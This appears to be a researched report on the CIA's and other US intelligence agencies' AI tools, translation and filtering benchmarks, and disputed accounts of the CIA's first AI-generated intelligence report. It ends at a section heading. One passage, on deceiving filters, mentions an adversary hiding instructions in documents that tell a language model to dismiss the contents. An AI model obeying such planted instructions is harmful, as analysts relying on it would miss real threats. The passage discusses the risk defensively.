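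Some of the newer sifting tools search by meaning. At the April 2026 summit, two recently retired CIA executives, Wayne McCool and Bruce Frost, explained how AI automates triage and "semantic search", SCSP reported. A semantic search for "fuel shortage" can find an article about long queues at petrol stations even if it doesn't contain those words. It isn't clear whether McCool and Frost were describing tools the CIA already had. Frost now works for Rhombus Power, which sells this kind of technology. McCool wanted analysts to be free to experiment widely, as long as unrefined results did not reach policymakers.

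### A chatbot that imitates foreign leaders

In January 2025 The New York Times revealed a CIA tool with a different purpose. The agency had spent two years developing a chatbot that lets analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers, according to the reprint in The Star, *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025). The chatbot helps analysts predict how foreign leaders will behave, which they have long done by writing profiles based on public information and intelligence from spies. An analyst could ask the virtual version of the president whose army is moving fuel whether an offer of talks would make him call off the exercise.

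Mulchandani said that the agency had got the tool "out to production", a software term for being in real use, so it was no longer a pilot by January 2025. The article doesn't include the number of users or any evidence that the virtual leaders' answers resemble the real leaders' behavior.

The CIA could test that by giving the chatbot only material from before some decision, asking what the leader would do, and comparing the answer with what happened. The decision would have to be more recent than the language model's training data, because otherwise the model might already contain the outcome. A written profile can state that nobody knows who advises the president on defence, but even a chatbot that scored well would probably give a confident answer when playing the president, unless its developers had trained it to admit ignorance.

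The agency seems to have wanted publicity for the chatbot. Scott Nover wrote in *Can the CIA’s AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?* that, unlike with many of its initiatives, the CIA "actually wants the public to know" about this one. Mulchandani's job was to make it easier for technology companies to sell to the CIA, and Gallina told the Times that companies would be keener to work with the agency if it shared more about how it used technology. The chatbot was a good advertisement, so it may not be typical of what the agency builds, but it shows that the CIA's AI projects go beyond processing data and translating. Like OSIRIS, it was already in use by early 2025, and would count as a trial that year only if the agency was testing a new version.

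### Moving tools onto classified networks

Officials became much more open about AI on classified networks between 2024 and 2025. In May 2024 Mulchandani would not tell Bajak whether the CIA was using generative AI for anything major on those networks. Microsoft had just offered a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 for top-secret networks, but it still needed accreditation. In January 2025, according to The Star, the outgoing director, William Burns, said that new tools had helped analysts process secretly acquired information and the "avalanche" of public material. By July Ellis was talking about bringing models onto classified systems and expected officers to use them every day. He implied that some did not yet, telling The Washington Times that if AI hadn't transformed the way they worked, it soon would.

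This move may account for a good part of the roughly 300 projects, though no official has said so. Getting a tool to work on a classified network takes more than installing it. Nixon gave Janes the example of a tool that works well on public text. On classified reports, it might return "top secret" as the most common term and Washington or London as the location, because it has picked up the markings at the top and bottom of each document. The company's engineers then have to help the CIA adjust the tool to the way different agencies format their reports. A single tool could therefore go through separate trials on public and secret material, which the agency might reasonably count as two projects.

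In May 2025, Raman, who by then headed the CIA's Office of Artificial Intelligence, said her office had created a central platform for deploying AI models and a searchable repository of tools and datasets, according to Vanderbilt University's *AI is a strategic necessity in modern intelligence work, national security*. Neither translates or sifts information itself, but an office that wants to summarise its own files can find and try an existing tool instead of commissioning a new one. That makes small trials easier to run and a count of 300 easier to reach. Ellis's staff could have taken their figure from the repository, although neither he nor Raman has connected the two.

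CIA officials do not seem to have named any new sifting or translation tool in 2026. Defense One reported that the AI co-workers that are supposed to help with triage and flag trends were still a plan when Ellis spoke in April. In June Ratcliffe announced a more basic project, an "aggressive data sprint" to standardise data across the agency, combine its holdings and train officers to use the new capabilities. Inconsistent data can lead even a very good model to miss connections. If three offices spell a supply officer's Arabic name in three different ways, a program that treats the spellings as three people will not link reports of him at the northern base, at the border and at a fuel depot in the capital.

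## Experiments on machine translation and sifting

Universities and companies publicly test software for both jobs Ellis mentioned, translation and processing large datasets. They use material such as YouTube videos, social media posts and research papers. The software's scores indicate what this kind of software can do, but not how well the CIA's own tools work.

### How researchers score translations

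A sentence can have many good translations, so an answer key can't settle whether a machine translated it correctly. The most trusted method is to have people who know both languages mark the errors. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the best-known test each year. In the 2025 test, described in Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues' *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025), annotators highlighted each error, labeled it minor or major, and then scored the passage from 0 to 100. Turning fifteen fuel trucks into fifty should count as a major error, and clumsy word order as a minor one. For two language pairs, the annotators also sorted the errors by type and a formula deducted points for each, so a perfect translation scored zero and all others scored below zero.

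An average of 90 on the first scale doesn't mean that 90 per cent of passages are correct. *Pterodactyl* (2026), a paper on automated scoring, treats a passage as error-free only if it scores at least 85 and has no marked error. A long, smooth passage with one wrong number might still get a respectable score, though that number may be what matters most to an intelligence officer. The scoring method also affects which system ranks first. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared several methods and got inconsistent rankings of the same systems.

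Scoring translations by hand is slow, so developers also use automatic metrics. Older ones such as BLEU count the words and short phrases that a machine translation shares with a human one. Newer ones are AI models that estimate the score a person would give, and some don't need a human translation for comparison.

Automatic metrics can be badly wrong, especially when developers train a system to score well on them. Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers did this, and the system came first in WMT's automatic rankings for all but one language pair. Human annotators often placed it lower, and in Egyptian Arabic they gave it 3.2 out of 100.

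*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that used automatic metrics to choose the best of up to 26 machine translations for each of 3,277 documents. In 154 cases the chosen translation appeared to be in the wrong language, often fluent Russian instead of Kazakh. Nine of these were false alarms, in which the checking software misidentified correct Indonesian as Malay. A separate language check solved the problem, but only because the researchers had thought to look for it.

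### Results by language

WMT25 covered 60 translation systems. Its texts included news, fiction, social media posts and speech, with roughly 9,000 words of each, and people scored about half of the material. For most language pairs this produced between 6,500 and 8,700 scores. Some of the results for translation out of English were:

| English into | Human translator | Best machine |
|---|---|---|
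| Bhojpuri (India and Nepal) | 92.6 | 94.9 |
| Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| Maasai (Kenya) | 9.6 | 9.8 |

Different people marked each language, so scores can be compared only within a row. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest machine translator overall and reached the top group in 14 of 16 language pairs. The human translations reached it in only six of the 15 pairs that had them, although the annotators' taste in style may have affected this. The organisers chose texts they expected to be difficult, so the systems would probably score higher on ordinary writing. Newer models have also come out since.

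Bhojpuri and Maasai are both "low-resource" languages, meaning that developers have little text to train on, but the results are very different. Kocmi and colleagues call translation into Maasai largely unusable, and the systems often produced Swahili instead. The test may be partly at fault, because the human translation did no better and the Maasai annotators agreed with each other only weakly (a correlation of 0.17, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

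Few people know rare languages, which makes it hard to translate them and to test software on them. None of the researchers behind *Pterodactyl* speaks Northern Sámi, a language of northern Scandinavia. To build a trial set, they assumed that 1,000 existing passages were correct and damaged another 1,000 at random, for instance by deleting words. They acknowledged that this was nowhere near equivalent to a real test. An intelligence service would have the same trouble judging software it relies on for a language that nobody on its staff knows.

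Some evidence supports the CIA's practice of having experts correct machine drafts in difficult languages. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked the 2026 WMT entries in 21 language pairs. Machine translations edited by people came first or second in every pair that included them, with an average rank of 1.3, compared with 13.3 for translations that people wrote from scratch. However, software produced the rankings, and it may simply give higher scores to polished text.

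None of the 16 language pairs that people scored in 2025 involved translation into English, which is what an American intelligence service mostly needs. Training on so much English should make it easier for a model to write English well, but it doesn't help the model interpret a conversation between two Arabic-speaking officers.

### Slang, dialect and bad recordings

The best systems handled informal writing better than one might expect. On posts from the social network Mastodon, the top scores ranged from 83.4 to 96.0 across all languages except Maasai. WMT planned to make its 2026 test harder by asking systems to reproduce slang such as "tbh" and stretched spellings.

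Speech was the hardest material in 2025. In Russian, the top score was 94.8 for fiction but 77.0 for speech. Part of the gap arose because the organisers chose difficult speech but had too few stories to do the same for fiction. They attribute the low speech scores mainly to errors in the automatic transcripts that most systems used.

*NADI 2026* (Sullivan, Talafha and colleagues, 2026) tested the translation of spoken Arabic dialects into English, a task closer to the fuel-truck recording. The test had 6,780 utterances in eight dialects. The leading entry scored 14.19 out of 100 on BLEU, which by a common rule of thumb means readers would struggle to get the gist. It scored 27.46 on Jordanian speech, 8.51 on Moroccan and 0.39 on Emirati. The Emirati score is so low that a technical fault seems more likely than an exceptionally hard dialect. Very few teams entered, and the only one to publish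 its method had adapted an existing speech model called Whisper. A leading commercial model might do much better.

More teams entered the transcription tests. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. On recordings the organisers had degraded to imitate a very poor connection, the best team's rate was 43 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for Whisper without adaptation. On clearer recordings of mixed dialects, the best rate was 44 per cent. The top teams did much better on Tunisian speech containing a lot of French and English, where their rates seem to have been around 15 per cent.

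These error rates somewhat overstate the problem. Arabic dialects have no standard spelling, so the scoring can count a word as wrong when a native speaker would accept it. A transcript with many errors can also be good enough for triage, as long as the word for "fuel" is transcribed correctly, but it would be a poor basis for a raw report that gives the number of trucks.

A transcript also loses the speaker's tone. *The Interspeech 2026 Challenge on Transfer of Pragmatic Intent in Speech-to-Speech Translation* (Ward, de Korte and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of systems that turn speech in one language directly into speech in another. The best system scored 1.2 points below human performance on a five-point scale for conveying what speakers intended. If a supply officer says "Of course the trucks will be on time" sarcastically, a translation that leaves out the sarcasm reverses the meaning.

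### Recall, precision and a million messages

Researchers usually describe a filter with two numbers. *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* (2026) gives the standard formulas, which for messages are:

- recall = relevant messages flagged ÷ all relevant messages
- precision = relevant messages flagged ÷ all messages flagged

Suppose an agency collects 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 matter. Its filter catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest.

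| | Matter | Don't matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is 95 per cent, but precision is only 95 ÷ 10,094, or about 0.9 per cent. More than 99 of every 100 flagged messages are useless, because even a small error rate produces thousands of false alarms when almost every message is irrelevant. The filter is still very valuable because it saves so much reading. At a minute per message, one person would need about eight working years to read all million messages, but about four weeks to read the flagged ones.

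This filter is 99 per cent accurate, since it sorts about 990,000 of the million messages correctly. But a program that flagged nothing would be 99.99 per cent accurate, so accuracy is of very little use in judging a filter without recall and precision.

Recall is the harder of the two to measure in real work. Readers find the false alarms as they go through the messages the filter selected, but nobody reads the 989,906 it discarded. If the agency checked 10,000 of the discarded messages at random, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five that the filter had wrongly rejected.

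The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), part of ODNI, ran a programme called MATERIAL, in which teams built systems to answer English queries from text and speech in low-resource languages. The programme's scoring formula penalised false alarms heavily. It starts from 1, subtracts the share of relevant documents the system missed, and then subtracts 40 times the share of irrelevant documents it returned. The filter in the example would score 1 − 0.05 − 0.40 = 0.55.

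MATERIAL's teams did considerably better than that. *Beyond Ranked Lists* (2025), by the team that won five of the six contests, reports best scores of 0.84 for text and 0.72 for speech in Farsi, 0.83 and 0.74 in Kazakh, and 0.85 and 0.80 in Georgian. A system that scored 0.85 while missing 5 per cent of the relevant documents would have returned only 0.25 per cent of the irrelevant ones, or about 2,500 false alarms in the example instead of 9,999.

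Those results are old. The teams received only about 40 hours of mostly telephone speech per language, according to *Improving low-resource ASR performance with untranscribed out-of-domain data* (2021). Yet most of the test recordings were broadcasts, according to *Combining Unsupervised and Text Augmented Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021). *Cross-language Information Retrieval* (2021) points out that search results in speech also take longer to check, because people can skim text but have to listen to a recording.

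### Language models as filters

Much of the recent evidence on language models as filters comes from academic research. Researchers writing a systematic review, which surveys all the studies on a question, first screen thousands of titles and abstracts to decide which papers to read. As with triage, missing a relevant item is worse than letting in an irrelevant one.

*Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) compared language models' choices with those that human reviewers had made for 24 published reviews. The full set has 34,528 papers, of which 4,197 are relevant. To save money, the researchers ran most of the newer models on a sample of about 5 per cent. GPT-5.5 missed 59 per cent of the relevant papers, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 61 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 missed 62 per cent. GPT-4o, a much older model, missed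 only 36 per cent. The newer models were more selective, so more of what they accepted was relevant (75 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, against 51 per cent for GPT-4o).

A model that rejects too much may only need different instructions. In the team's earlier paper, *SESR-Eval* (2025), models rated papers on a scale, and the researchers could choose the minimum rating for acceptance. As they raised it, precision rose from 12 to 50 per cent and recall fell. Accepting every paper would also have given a precision of about 12 per cent, since about 12 per cent of the papers were relevant. The researchers wanted recall above 95 per cent with precision around 50 per cent, and none of the models achieved both.

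Other experiments that Huotala and colleagues summarise were much more successful. Sujau and colleagues had GPT-4o rank 2,905 papers on diseases that spread from animals to people. It kept 95 per cent of the relevant ones and cut the reading by at least 70 per cent. Qiu and colleagues tuned their method in stages and missed no relevant papers, but wrongly accepted between 7 and 14 per cent of the irrelevant ones. That is an excellent result for a researcher with a few thousand abstracts, but at the same error rates a filter would wrongly flag between 70,000 and 144,000 of the million messages.

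The subject matter made more difference than the model. On average, the models that Huotala's team ran on the full set missed from 18 per cent of the relevant papers in one review to 85 per cent in another. Some reviews had vague criteria, or criteria that nobody could judge from an abstract. Rewriting the criteria helped only a little. An agency whose filter worked well on questions about fuel supplies would therefore still have to test it on questions about, say, army morale.

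The models also tended to agree with one another, partly because most of the irrelevant papers were easy to reject. A second model may therefore check the first less reliably than a second person would, because both models could miss the same papers.

### How errors add up along a chain

A recording has to get through several steps before an analyst sees it. Suppose software transcribes, translates and sifts 100 important recordings, each step is right 95 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent. About 95 recordings remain after the first step, 90 after the second and 86 after the third (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86). The agency loses about 14 important recordings, although an official could truthfully report that every tool was 95 per cent reliable. If a fourth program then summarises the rest with the same accuracy, about 81 remain.

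Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If every program fails on the same five noisy recordings, the other 95 get through. If each step fails on a different five, 85 get through, which is the worst case and close to the result for independent errors. A later step can also repair an earlier mistake, as when a translation program infers from the context that a garbled word must be "fuel", though the inference may be wrong.

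### People who rely on wrong output

Such errors can do harm when readers don't notice them. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) describes an experiment on ordinary users, only some of whom knew both languages. The translations contained errors that made them read unnaturally or changed the meaning. People who didn't know the original language relied on the translations too much, but when they experienced the effects of the errors, they reconsidered how much to rely on machine translation in future.

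An analyst who reads machine translations from Khmer without knowing Khmer is in much the same position. Analysts have more training than ordinary users in doubting their sources, so they may be more careful. But they may also rarely learn that a translation was wrong, and in the experiment, learning about errors changed people's minds. The CIA could imitate the experiment in training by giving analysts flawed translations and then showing them their mistakes.

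There doesn't seem to be a comparable public experiment on people who work with filtered messages. The corresponding mistake would be to take a lack of messages about something as evidence that it isn't happening. If the filter has discarded the only conversation about fuel trucks, an analyst might write that there is no sign of unusual fuel deliveries. Trusting the filter too little is also a danger, because someone who has just dismissed 200 false alarms may only glance at the next message.

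### Secret material, tuned models and deception

The CIA's recordings may be worse than any in these tests, but its officers often know who is speaking and what they said last week, which should help. The share of messages that matter is also secret, and precision depends heavily on it. If 10,000 of the million messages mattered instead of 100, the same filter would flag 9,500 useful messages and 9,900 useless ones, raising its precision from 0.9 per cent to 49 per cent.

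The agency can also tune models on its own archives, which hold many real conversations that linguists have already transcribed and translated. Tuning can help a lot. In the poor-connection test at NADI 2026, the leading team's combination of adapted models made about half as many errors as unadapted Whisper. Public scores for general-purpose models may therefore understate how well the CIA's tools work. But tuned models can also fail on unfamiliar material. A program that Sullivan and colleagues trained to identify Arabic dialects was right 81 per cent of the time on the kind of recordings it had learned from, and 29 per cent of the time on new ones. The best team in the contest reached 56 per cent. A tool that the CIA tuned on one army's conversations could do just as badly on another's.

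A foreign army might try to fool a filter, unlike people who post on Mastodon or write research abstracts. If it slipped talk of fuel into 10,000 harmless messages and the filter flagged them all, the number of flagged messages would double. It could also have two officers discuss an invented delivery near a microphone it had discovered. The software might transcribe and translate the lie perfectly and rank it near the top, because it would match what the analysts were looking for. An adversary could also hide instructions in a document telling the language model to treat the contents as unimportant. None of the tests described here included such an opponent, so they provide no estimate of how often these tricks would succeed.

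## The first intelligence report written by AI

In his April speech, Ellis said that AI had generated an intelligence report for the first time in the CIA's history. The witnesses each gave this about one sentence. None of them said what the report was about, how long or how secret it was, which model wrote it, who read it, or whether a person checked it first.

Based on the accounts, the report could have been anything from an unclassified two-paragraph summary of a Cambodian newscast, which a program wrote as a demonstration and eight people in one office read, to a ten-page top-secret assessment of Chinese chip factories that went to the president. The accounts don't establish that anyone outside the CIA received it.

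The report's date is less uncertain than its other details. According to Defense One, Ellis said in April 2026 that the CIA had produced it "recently", so late 2025 or the first three months of 2026 seems most likely.

Ellis expected AI co-workers to reach the CIA's analytic platforms "within the next couple of years", so they were presumably not there yet when AI generated the report. The report probably came from a separate tool or a one-off experiment.

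### From "generate" to "without humans"

People who heard Ellis described the report differently. Defense One wrote that the CIA used AI "to generate an intelligence report", and Raczynski, in Legal Tech Monitor, also wrote that AI generated it. The host, SCSP, called it the agency's "first-ever AI-assisted intelligence report". Politico, in Simple News Channel's copy, called it the "first-ever autonomous intelligence report".

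"Autonomous" and "AI-assisted" are nearly opposites, and neither is a direct quotation from Ellis. Politico's reporter may have taken "autonomous" from elsewhere in the speech, where Ellis said he expects AI to become an "autonomous mission partner" within a decade. It would be a little odd for Ellis to call a report autonomous if he expects autonomy to take up to a decade, though he could have meant the report as an early example of it.

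Later coverage mostly strengthened the claim but showed no sign of new reporting. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* credited Politico but changed "autonomous" to "fully autonomous". On 17 April Semafor announced a report "written without human involvement". Its article shares Politico's quotation about AI co-workers and makes the same points in much the same order, so it is probably a retelling. Further down, Semafor hedged only on whether the report was the first, writing that it "may be the first written with no human involvement".

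Three days later, *CIA's First Fully AI-Written Intelligence Report* (2026), on the intelligence blog UjasusiBlog, went further and said that generative AI had written the whole report without an analyst directing the work. Much of the article's other detail matches Defense One's story, which used only the word "generate". The article also weakened its headline's claim by discussing a report "signed off by a human" and listing the human role in such work as review after the fact.

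UjasusiBlog added that officials had declined to identify the topic, the model, the classification or the recipients, citing operational security. It named no official, and no other account includes a refusal. If the CIA did refuse, the report was probably a real intelligence product on a sensitive subject. But the blog may have presented a lack of detail as a refusal.

Ratcliffe could have said more about the report in June, when he gave a speech on technology at the CIA. The prepared text includes the claim that "widespread adoption of AI is transforming the way we do business", but does not mention the report. Perhaps the report was a minor experiment. He was also speaking to suppliers, who would have cared more about how the agency buys things.

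### Degrees of automation

The descriptions are easier to compare when the work is split into steps. Somebody or something has to choose the sources, reach the conclusions, write the text, and approve and send it. AI can take over more or fewer of these steps:

| | Chooses the sources | Reaches the conclusions | Writes the text | Approves and sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Person | Person | AI | Person |
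| Drafting | Person | AI | AI | Person |
| Research and drafting | AI | AI | AI | Person |
| Full automation | AI | AI | AI | AI |

AI could be used in four ways to write the assessment of the army with the fuel trucks. If AI does only the wording, an analyst decides that the army is preparing for an exercise, lists the reasons, and has a program turn the list into paragraphs. With drafting, the analyst gives the program the raw report and six satellite photographs, and the program proposes that the army is preparing for an exercise. With research and drafting, the analyst asks only whether an attack is likely, and an AI agent finds the evidence and writes the paper, which the analyst then reads and releases. With full automation, the paper reaches policymakers before anyone at the CIA has read it.

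| Description | Source | What it fits |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-assisted" | SCSP | Wording or drafting, and research and drafting at a stretch |
| AI used "to generate" it | Defense One | Drafting or anything beyond it |
| "Generated by AI" | Legal Tech Monitor | Drafting or anything beyond it |
| "Autonomous" | Simple News Channel, copying Politico | Research and drafting, or full automation |
| "Fully autonomous" | The Decoder | Full automation |
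| "Without human involvement" | Semafor | Full automation |
| "Written entirely" by AI | UjasusiBlog | Drafting or anything beyond it |

All four witnesses could have been describing the same event. Suppose an officer typed one request, an agent searched the files and wrote two pages, and a manager read them and sent them out. A listener might call that report autonomous because the agent wrote it, or AI-assisted because an officer requested it and a manager read it before it went out.

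Ellis's claim that the report was a first suggests that AI did more than polish its wording. By July 2025 he was telling officers that they would not succeed at the CIA unless they used AI models in their daily work, so someone had very likely already asked a model to tidy the prose of a report. OSIRIS had also been writing summaries with sources since 2023. The new report must have gone beyond both uses in some way. AI may have done more of the work, or the CIA may have formally issued the report as its own, whereas an OSIRIS summary may be seen only by the person who asked for it.

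Full automation is also unlikely, though the evidence against it is weaker. Ellis promised in the same speech that people would make the key decisions, and releasing a report in the CIA's name sounds like one. But an experimental report that stayed inside the CIA would not have needed that decision. The AI probably drafted the report, and may also have done the research, with a person approving the result.

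A report can be wrong even when a person is involved in producing it. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN reported in September 2026 that a false intelligence report had brought American forces close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East earlier that year. An analyst had used a chatbot, which misidentified the ship's cargo as components related to nuclear weapons. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, military aircraft were already in the air when a special operations command analyst discovered that AI had been used in the report. CNN could not find out what the cargo actually was. Neither newspaper connects the episode with the CIA's report.

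The Straits Times described the report as "prepared with the help of artificial intelligence", while The Jerusalem Post called it AI-generated. The chatbot may have supplied only a few words about the cargo in a report that a person otherwise wrote, yet the planned boarding depended on those words. A report can therefore depend heavily on AI even when AI wrote little of the text.

### A milestone for the Directorate of Operations

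Only Raczynski, writing in Legal Tech Monitor, called the report "a milestone for the Directorate of Operations". Finished assessments come mostly from the Directorate of Analysis, so if he is right, AI may have written only a raw report.

That would be a much smaller step than the headlines suggest. In the fuel truck example, the software would pick out the important lines from the translated conversation and put them into the usual format. It could write the whole report without having to judge whether the army was planning an attack.

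The job still has risks. The program must copy the number of trucks correctly, and it must not mention that one officer complained about the air conditioner, because the army could work out which room has a microphone in it. It also has to select what is worth reporting. If the officers spend an hour on football and ten seconds on a missing shipment of shells, a bad summary could cover the football and leave out the shells.

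There are some reasons to believe Raczynski. He specifically named the Directorate of Operations. An outsider who was guessing would more likely have attributed a written report to the CIA's analysts. He also had no obvious motive to add that detail, since a report by analysts would have made his article more dramatic. Finally, Operations' products are ordinarily called reports, while analysts' papers are more often called assessments.

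But Raczynski was careless with other details, and this would have been an easy mistake to make. The sentence appears in a list he headed "Key Operational Milestones", so he already had both "milestone" and "operations" in mind. Politico's account also suggests that analysts produced the report. In Simple News Channel's copy, the report is mentioned in a passage about analysis, in the same sentence where Ellis predicts a growing role for AI in the CIA's "analysis work". But Politico's reporter may have assumed, as many people would, that an intelligence report must come from analysts. Defense One and SCSP did not mention either directorate in connection with the report.

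One witness points to Operations and one indirect hint points to Analysis, so the report is about equally likely to have come from either. The answer matters a great deal to later commentary on the report. UjasusiBlog, for example, argued that a machine-produced report moves "the locus of analytical judgement from the officer to the model", and questioned whether such a report can meet the tradecraft standards. Both points are reasonable if the report was a finished assessment, but a raw report would involve little analytical judgement, and the standards would mostly not apply to it.

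### Whether the 300 projects led to the report

Ellis mentioned the projects and the report in the same speech, but that doesn't mean the report resulted from the projects. SCSP came closest to linking them when it wrote that the CIA was managing over 300 projects, "including the recent generation" of the report. But generating one report is an odd thing to call a project, and the sentence seems to combine two separate remarks.

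The other sources give less support, or none, for linking the report to the 300 projects. Defense One joined the two facts with "and". Legal Tech Monitor has them in different parts of Raczynski's article. Politico separated them most clearly. In Simple News Channel's copy of the Politico article, the report appears in the part on analysis, and the 300 projects come later, as examples of "other tasks beyond analysis". The reporter may have chosen that order, so it doesn't prove that Ellis kept them apart.

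Accounts by people who were apparently not present are more definite. According to UjasusiBlog, Ellis confirmed that one of the 300 projects had produced the report, but none of the four witnesses reported this. Particle.news' *CIA to Embed AI Coworkers in Analyst Tools After First Machine-Written Report* describes the announcement as "a shift from trials to daily use". That suggests the trials led to the report and then to the AI co-workers, but the co-workers were still only planned.

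The system behind the report was quite likely one of the 300 projects. The CIA had reason to count generously, and its staff would probably have included an experiment in writing whole reports. The main doubt is the date, since the system would fall outside the 2025 count if the agency first tried it in early 2026.

The claim that the projects led to the report is much stronger, and no source describes any steps connecting them. Such steps might have included analysts testing a summarising program and finding that it left out contrary evidence, developers fixing it, security officials clearing it for a classified network, and an office using it to write the report. The report could just as well have been a separate trial, or the work of a new model in a tool that the CIA already had.

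Even if one project produced the report, the others may have had nothing to do with it. A program that translates Khmer newspapers doesn't help develop one that writes reports unless somebody connects the two. Most of the roughly 300 projects were probably never meant to write reports, so a single report wouldn't be a poor result.

### "No human hands" at the geospatial agency

Another American intelligence agency was already routinely circulating machine-made products ten months before Ellis spoke. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) makes maps and analyses satellite images. In June 2025 its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said at another SCSP event that each of these machine-made products now carried the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*.

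Whitworth described the products as "100 percent machine-generated". He wanted military commanders, the defense secretary and the president to know this when reading them, so they could judge the risk and ask further questions. He suggested that NGA was the first of the 18 US intelligence organisations to use such a label routinely.

The label also has a matrix showing which steps a machine performed. Breaking Defense quoted Whitworth on two of them, exploitation and dissemination. Exploitation means getting information out of an image, for instance by counting vehicles, and dissemination means sending the result to readers. Suppose a satellite photographs the army's northern base:

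- A program counts fifteen trucks, and a person sends out the count. The machine did the exploitation only.
- A person counts the trucks, and software forwards the count to everyone who follows that army. The machine did the dissemination only.
- A program counts the trucks and sends out the result. Possibly nobody at NGA has looked at the photograph.

A commander would want to know which of these had happened before ordering a strike. Software fills in the label automatically from information in the product, so the label is only as accurate as that information. An NGA spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the agency could not release the template or its full wording, so the matrix may cover more steps than the two Whitworth named.

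Whitworth applied the phrase "no human hands" to "that particular template and that particular dissemination", so people may still be involved elsewhere in the process. He also said that a person may need to double-check the model's work on targeting, warnings of attack and the safety of navigation. Perhaps NGA sends out routine products unchecked and holds back those in which an error would be dangerous.

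People can also check a model before using it, instead of checking each product. The previous month, Whitworth (2025) announced in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* that NGA had accredited two AI models under a pilot programme meant to ensure that such models are reliable. This approach suits a narrow task that a model repeats many times. Testers can compare thousands of its truck counts with the right answers to work out how often it is wrong. This would be much harder for papers on what foreign armies intend, because each paper addresses a different question and the right answer may not be known for months.

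Comparing the CIA with NGA requires care, partly because their tasks differ. Software for NGA's Maven programme finds and identifies objects in images and video, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, and Whitworth spoke of millions of detections a day. He also said that automation had cut the time to produce a map from about two months to 20 minutes, which let the agency make 7,500 maps of Latin America in about eight weeks. NGA's machine-made products may therefore be mostly maps and marked-up photographs with little text. A reader can check a claim that there are fifteen trucks by counting them in the picture, but checking a CIA report, which could consist entirely of prose, would mean going back to the sources.

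The report Ellis announced is therefore a first for the CIA, and Defense One's phrase "for the first time in its history" is accurate. Semafor suggests that no earlier intelligence report had been written without people, which is doubtful unless "written" excludes maps and images. NGA was also ahead in one respect, because it had a standard product and a label for it, while Ellis announced a single report.

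A label like NGA's would resolve many of the questions about that report, at least for the people cleared to read it. Besides exploitation and dissemination, it would need to show whether a person or a machine translated the sources, chose among them, reached the conclusions and reviewed the text. None of the accounts of Ellis's speech mentions such a label.

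## Experiments on AI drafting and checking of reports

Ellis expects AI co-workers to help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the tradecraft standards in Directive 203. No public experiment seems to have scored AI-written reports against those standards. The US Air Force's Air University lists how to do so among its open research questions, in *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*. The Air Force intelligence office that posed the question noted that a model can give different answers to identical inputs and invent its sources.

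Researchers have tested several parts of the job separately, mostly on public documents.

### Briefing a commander in 30 minutes

*The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to an analyst's ordinary work. Twenty-nine soldiers, recruited through a German master's programme in intelligence, had to brief a commander on the 2017 poison gas attack on Khan Shaykhun in Syria. They had half an hour and 50 news articles, about a third of them irrelevant. Fourteen soldiers used an AI tool called deepCOM, which answered questions and cited its sources, summarised articles, and labelled names and places. The other 15 used an ordinary keyword search. Seven experienced analysts, who took almost four hours on average, supplied the answer key.

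The soldiers with AI scored over six and a half points higher on a test of 21 items worth one to three points each. They did better on short-answer questions. The researchers found no significant difference on questions that called for an argument, but with groups this small they could easily have missed one. The AI group's probability estimates were also closer to the experts', but its members were no more confident in their estimates than the other soldiers were.

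The tool failed both trick questions. One was about which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the gas attack. None had, but the tool always found a passage that seemed to fit. An analyst who asked such a tool which border unit the fuel trucks were supplying might get the name of a unit even if there was no such unit. Newer models may be better at rejecting a false premise.

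### Drafting judgments

Writing a whole report is harder. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) tests models on three stages of reporting about hackers: choosing the articles that matter, searching for more information, and drafting a report, which is scored partly on criteria from human experts. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of the field, describes what appears to be the same test. The models could produce structured drafts, but none wrote reports that analysts would accept when the task was to work out who was behind a complex attack, which is effectively a key judgment. The review also found no paper that measured whether people make better decisions with AI-assisted intelligence.

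Research in finance provides some evidence of how AI affects the accuracy of forecasts. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) examines investment analysts' reports from 2022 to 2024, when the data company FactSet added AI to its platform. Reports that drew on FactSet became richer and appeared sooner, but their forecasts became less accurate relative to other analysts'. The AI may have produced false information, or the analysts may have had more material than they could digest. Either could happen at the CIA, where speed is one of the main reasons for adopting AI.

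A tool can also help by showing that the evidence doesn't settle the question. *GroundWork* (2026) describes a program for mapping arguments and demonstrates it on five public assessments of the supply of rare-earth magnets. The analyst writes two opposing five-year judgments and compares both with the same documents. Neither is well supported, because much of the evidence describes conditions that both judgments share, such as limited domestic magnet production. The fuel trucks are ambiguous evidence for the same reason, since an army needs fuel for an exercise as well as for an attack. This was a demonstration, so it doesn't provide a success rate.

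### The REASON programme

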